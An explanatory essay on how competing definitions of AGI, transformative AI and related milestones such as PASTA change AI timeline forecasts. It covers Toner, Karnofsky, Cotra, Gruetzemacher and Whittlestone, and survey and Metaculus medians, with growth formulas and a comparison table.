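Toner thinks "AGI" was a useful term when all AI was narrow. People disagreed about what it meant, but existing systems were so far from meeting any definition that the differences hardly mattered. She compares the concept to a cloud, which has a clear position from a distance but no clear edge up close. Today's systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some definitions and fall well short of others. AI's abilities are so uneven that years could pass between meeting one definition and meeting the next. People have seriously claimed that AGI arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others still expect it to take a decade or more.

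She finds that people use the word for two purposes. The first is to predict a sudden change in the world, and for this she recommends naming the development that would cause it. Fully automated AI research could lead to very rapid progress, AI as adaptable as humans could lead to massive job losses that never reverse, and self-sufficient AI could keep running without people. The second is to say that AI still has a long way to go. She thinks "superintelligence" still works for that because it remains far enough away, though one of her readers replied that misleading definitions of that word are already appearing too.

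Toner recommends that people who expect AI to transform the world use vivid, concrete milestones, an idea she credits partly to Cotra. Her examples include the death of all humans, probes travelling to other stars at nearly the speed of light, and a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. She argues that phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" bore people and let each reader imagine something different.

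Toner is right that a forecast of AGI means little without a definition, and naming a specific development makes it much easier to see what two forecasters disagree about. But some of her replacements aren't specific. "As adaptable as humans" raises the same questions as AGI, such as which tasks count and which humans to compare with. Her vivid milestones are clearer, but they could come long after the changes people want to prepare for. One is energy output growing tenfold in a year, which means doubling more than three times. Binder expects a fully automated economy to double only about once a year. If energy output grew at that rate, machines could be doing all the world's work without reaching Toner's milestone.

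## Terms that name what changes in the world, and how they move a forecast

An effect threshold is a milestone defined by a change in the world, such as energy output growing tenfold in a year. The best known is transformative AI (TAI). People who use the term care more about how much society changes after a machine arrives than about how the machine compares with a person.

### From the industrial revolution to a test of jobs

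In 2016 the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much to spend on the risks of advanced AI. It wanted one term for any AI that could affect a huge number of people, whether or not it resembled a human mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

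Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, admitted that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
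- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that itself becomes the main cause of such a transition.

Karnofsky made the term precise enough to forecast by describing an ability. His test of jobs and wages doesn't mention any effect on society. He thought AI that met this detailed definition would quite likely meet the general one too, though neither strictly implies the other. He also expected that TAI could arrive without AGI, if AI became very good at a few important things. He gave TAI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

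Most readers misunderstood the general definition. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

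### Three levels of transformation

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) divide transformative AI into levels according to how broad and how extreme a change it causes. At every level, the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war.
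- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. A general rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI also changes measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative AI, so two people who both forecast "TAI" may mean changes of very different sizes. On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, AI would count as transformative even if it spread as slowly as electricity did, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

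Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear case of a single technology causing a radical transformation on its own. The industrial revolution came from a cluster of technologies and other changes in society. AI may be an exception because it is a family of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning.

### Shares of work and rates of growth

Transformative AI (TAI) is easier to measure when it is defined by a share of work than by a resemblance to the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define it as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. When they surveyed researchers at three AI conferences in 2018, they didn't use the term but asked when AI could feasibly do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as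 well as a typical person. These questions, like Karnofsky's jobs test, are about what AI is able to do, whereas the definition requires that it actually replace people.

Other forecasters use economic growth. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra noted that the world economy's growth rate had risen about tenfold over the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year to 1%. She required AI to cause another tenfold rise, to between 20% and 30% a year. An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in

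ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

years. At 3% growth, doubling takes about 23 years. At 20% it takes just under four, and at 30% under three. Binder's fully automated economy, which doubles about once a year, would easily pass.

Cotra's definition assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable, so slow adoption can't delay the date when the AI counts as transformative. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown with faster adoption.

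### PASTA as a link between ability and effect

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed" to speed up science and technology, an ability that would lead to transformative change. He calls such AI PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It could be one system or many. Some systems might write papers, others design or criticise blueprints, and "manager" systems could divide the work among them.

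Computers already help with research, but progress still depends on human minds, whose number grows slowly. PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) would remove this limit because people could copy it. Some of its discoveries would make PASTA cheaper to run, allowing more copies to make more discoveries. Karnofsky argues that this loop could cause explosive progress without AGI, since PASTA would not need abilities unrelated to research.

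The definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up has to be. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with five spent on design, analysis and paperwork and five on waiting for patients' results. If PASTA did all the human work instantly, a new drug would still take five years, which is a valuable improvement but not an explosive one. PASTA's abilities therefore best predict its effect in fields with little waiting, such as mathematics, unless it also finds ways to shorten the waits elsewhere. No existing system qualifies as PASTA, because people still choose most of the questions and do most of the laboratory work.

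### The trouble with waiting for an effect

Society can take decades to change after an invention, so forecasters who use an effect threshold may confirm that AI is transformative long after anyone could prepare. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, stresses the difference between when developers build TAI and when it transforms society. Irreversibility is especially hard to confirm early, because it depends on whether anyone could later undo the change.

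The date of TAI also depends on policy and adoption. Suppose two countries have the same AI system, but only one lets it practise medicine and law. The system might transform that country and leave the other much as it was. A forecast of TAI is therefore partly a forecast about laws, unions and management. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make this point about surveillance, arguing that whether AI permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology.

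A narrow system can also cross an effect threshold. Convergence Analysis imagines AI that makes energy so cheap that poverty ends, and AI that helps someone design a virus that kills nearly everyone. Either would transform the world, but neither would need to do ordinary work such as keeping a shop's accounts. Reaching TAI is therefore weak evidence that AI can fill the human niche.

A definition of TAI can largely avoid depending on adoption by asking what would happen if people used the AI widely. Epoch AI defined TAI this way for a forecasting model, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly refer to AI's "potential" to cause change. But people can't measure a hypothetical outcome, so they have to judge whether an AI meets the definition.

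Developers can't meet an effect threshold just by training a model for a test, because a system with perfect scores that nobody finds useful would not raise productivity. An ability threshold is more useful for preparation because it can give earlier warning. Economic statistics are better for checking afterwards whether the ability mattered as much as people expected.

### One system judged by every term

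Imagine an AI system that does all remote work at expert level. It controls no robots, and in half the jobs it can do, it costs more than a person.

People who work remotely may overestimate how much of the economy remote work makes up. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all US wages. The share of jobs that can be done from home is lower in poorer countries.

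Most definitions of AGI ignore cost, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a limit on it. Its definition, used for a large forecasting panel, requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as a person.

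| Term | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not | Remote work appears to be less than half of valuable work |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace) | No | It can't do physical tasks and often costs too much |
| High-level machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom) | Unclear | It depends on how one counts professions |
| Expert AGI (Morris) | Yes | It does most cognitive tasks at expert level, and cost is irrelevant |
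| A score of 100 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably | Doing every remote job should require nearly all ten abilities |
| Full AGI (Aguirre) | Yes, if it learns efficiently and works alone | The definition covers only intellectual tasks |
| AGI (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | It does almost all human cognitive tasks |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Depends on the price | It may cost up to five times as much as a person |
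| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | No | Physical tasks count |
| Artificial superintelligence (*From AGI to ASI*) | No | It matches experts but doesn't exceed large groups of them |
| Self-sufficient AI population (Cotra) | No | It can't repair a power station |
| PASTA (Karnofsky) | No | People still do the laboratory work |
| TAI, general definition (Karnofsky) | Unknown | It depends on the effects |
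| TAI, jobs test (Karnofsky) | No | It does less than half of all work at human cost |
| TAI (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | No | It can't replace people in half of all work |
| TAI, tenfold growth (Cotra) | Probably not | Physical work limits growth |
| Narrowly transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Almost certainly | It could permanently change office work |
| Transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Probably | Its potential effects would reach most areas of life |
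| Radically transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Unknown | It depends on how far faster research raises growth |

The bottleneck formula limits how much growth the system could cause. If the affordable half of remote work accounts for half of remote work's 46% share of US wages, the system could take over work worth about 23% of US wages. Even if it did that work instantly, output would rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − 0.23), or about 1.3, which equals one year of growth at the top of Cotra's range. To sustain that growth rate, the system would have to speed up research enough to make physical work more productive too.

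Some of these verdicts could change quickly. Within a year or two, a fall in running costs might settle whether the Forecasting Research Institute's definition is met. The terms that require physical work would take longer to meet because they depend on building robots.

### Medians from 2028 to 2098

Recent forecasts of advanced AI differ by about 70 years, and they also ask about different milestones.

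| Milestone | Forecasters | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, 2026 | Mid-2027 to early 2028 |
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
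| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The two questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, have overlapping requirements. The question about weakly general AI requires a system to hold a conversation, solve language puzzles, do school mathematics and learn an old video game. The harder question requires stronger results and the ability to assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands. Its median forecast is about four years later.

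The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder, AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods starts from *U*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers now. If *U* − 1 doubles every *τ* months, it reaches the level of an automated coder, *U*\*, after

*τ* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for *U*, 20 for *U*\* and five months for *τ*, which gives about 21 months and a date in the first half of 2028. He reaches slightly earlier dates by comparing actual progress with the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. His colleague Brendan Halstead is more cautious and puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%.

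The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Arrival here means that most of the panel agrees AGI exists. Multiplying the 50% conditional chance by 2050 by that 80% gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40%. The experts also give a conditional 75% chance by 2065, so the unconditional chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the condition.

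### When the wording moves the date

The largest gap in the table comes from a single survey. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys led by Grace, asks some researchers when AI will be able to do every task and others when it will be able to do every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest round, with 1,580 researchers, gave medians of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

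Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it is 56 years later. Neither question is about adoption, so expected delays by employers don't explain the gap. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording may contribute. The gap may arise because "task" makes people think of something short and self-contained, such as translating a letter, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon or a teacher is responsible for.

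The gap has lasted since Grace and her colleagues ran the first round in 2016, when the medians were 45 years for tasks and 120 for occupations. Quoting either date alone would therefore be misleading. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions from an earlier round and recommends a range. On that analysis, researchers give a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

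These surveys also probably include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who see the newest models first. The surveys sample published authors, and Portfolio notes that these researchers publish less than they used to. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

### Definitions and beliefs

The effect of a definition is clearest when the same people answer several questions. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 50% of paid human tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% therefore moved the date by 40 years. Requiring a single broad system instead of many narrow ones moved the 90% date by only seven and a half years.

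Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, using a much stricter definition, give AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. The groups are different and the poll is small, so definitions may not explain the whole gap.

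The institute's panel also forecast AI's effects, using a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The experts gave an average 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, which is higher than the roughly 20% chance they gave to AGI by 2039. Either they agree with Karnofsky that AI can transform society without being fully general, or they answered the two questions inconsistently, as groups of researchers seem to do when asked about tasks and occupations.

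When people answer the same question, differences between their forecasts reflect differences in belief. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record), 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Cotra and Lee share a definition of self-sufficient AI but disagree by decades about when it will exist. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

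People can also agree about what AI will be able to do and disagree about its consequences. Forecasters can separate these beliefs by all assuming the same progress in AI. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. In a larger study summarised in Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, economists considered a scenario in which AI could do years of research in days by 2030. They expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 61.9% to 59.3%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. The economists thus expected a fairly modest loss of work even with AI far beyond today's, perhaps because 2030 leaves employers little time to adapt.

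*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, where the survey originated. In the survey, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Part of this second gap may reflect the groups' different jobs rather than disagreement about AI, since coding is easier to automate than nursing. People who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and this link is about equally strong in both groups. Their disagreement about unemployment therefore seems to come mainly from different expectations of what AI will be able to do.

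Some published dates only partly reflect what the forecasters believe. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI develops as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down. Epoch AI's earlier forecasting model gave a median date of 2036 for TAI with its default settings, but *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that those settings extrapolated past trends and did not represent the staff's overall view. A forecaster could accept either calculation and still expect a later date.

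How much a definition matters also depends on how fast a forecaster expects AI to progress. In Kokotajlo's formula, raising the threshold for an automated coder from a 20-fold speed-up to a 32-fold one delays the forecast date by less than four months, because he expects such fast growth. For the researchers surveyed in 2018, raising the threshold from 90% of tasks to 99% added 25 years. People who expect very rapid progress can therefore give similar dates even when they disagree about definitions, but the choice of term may shift the date by decades for people who expect slow progress.
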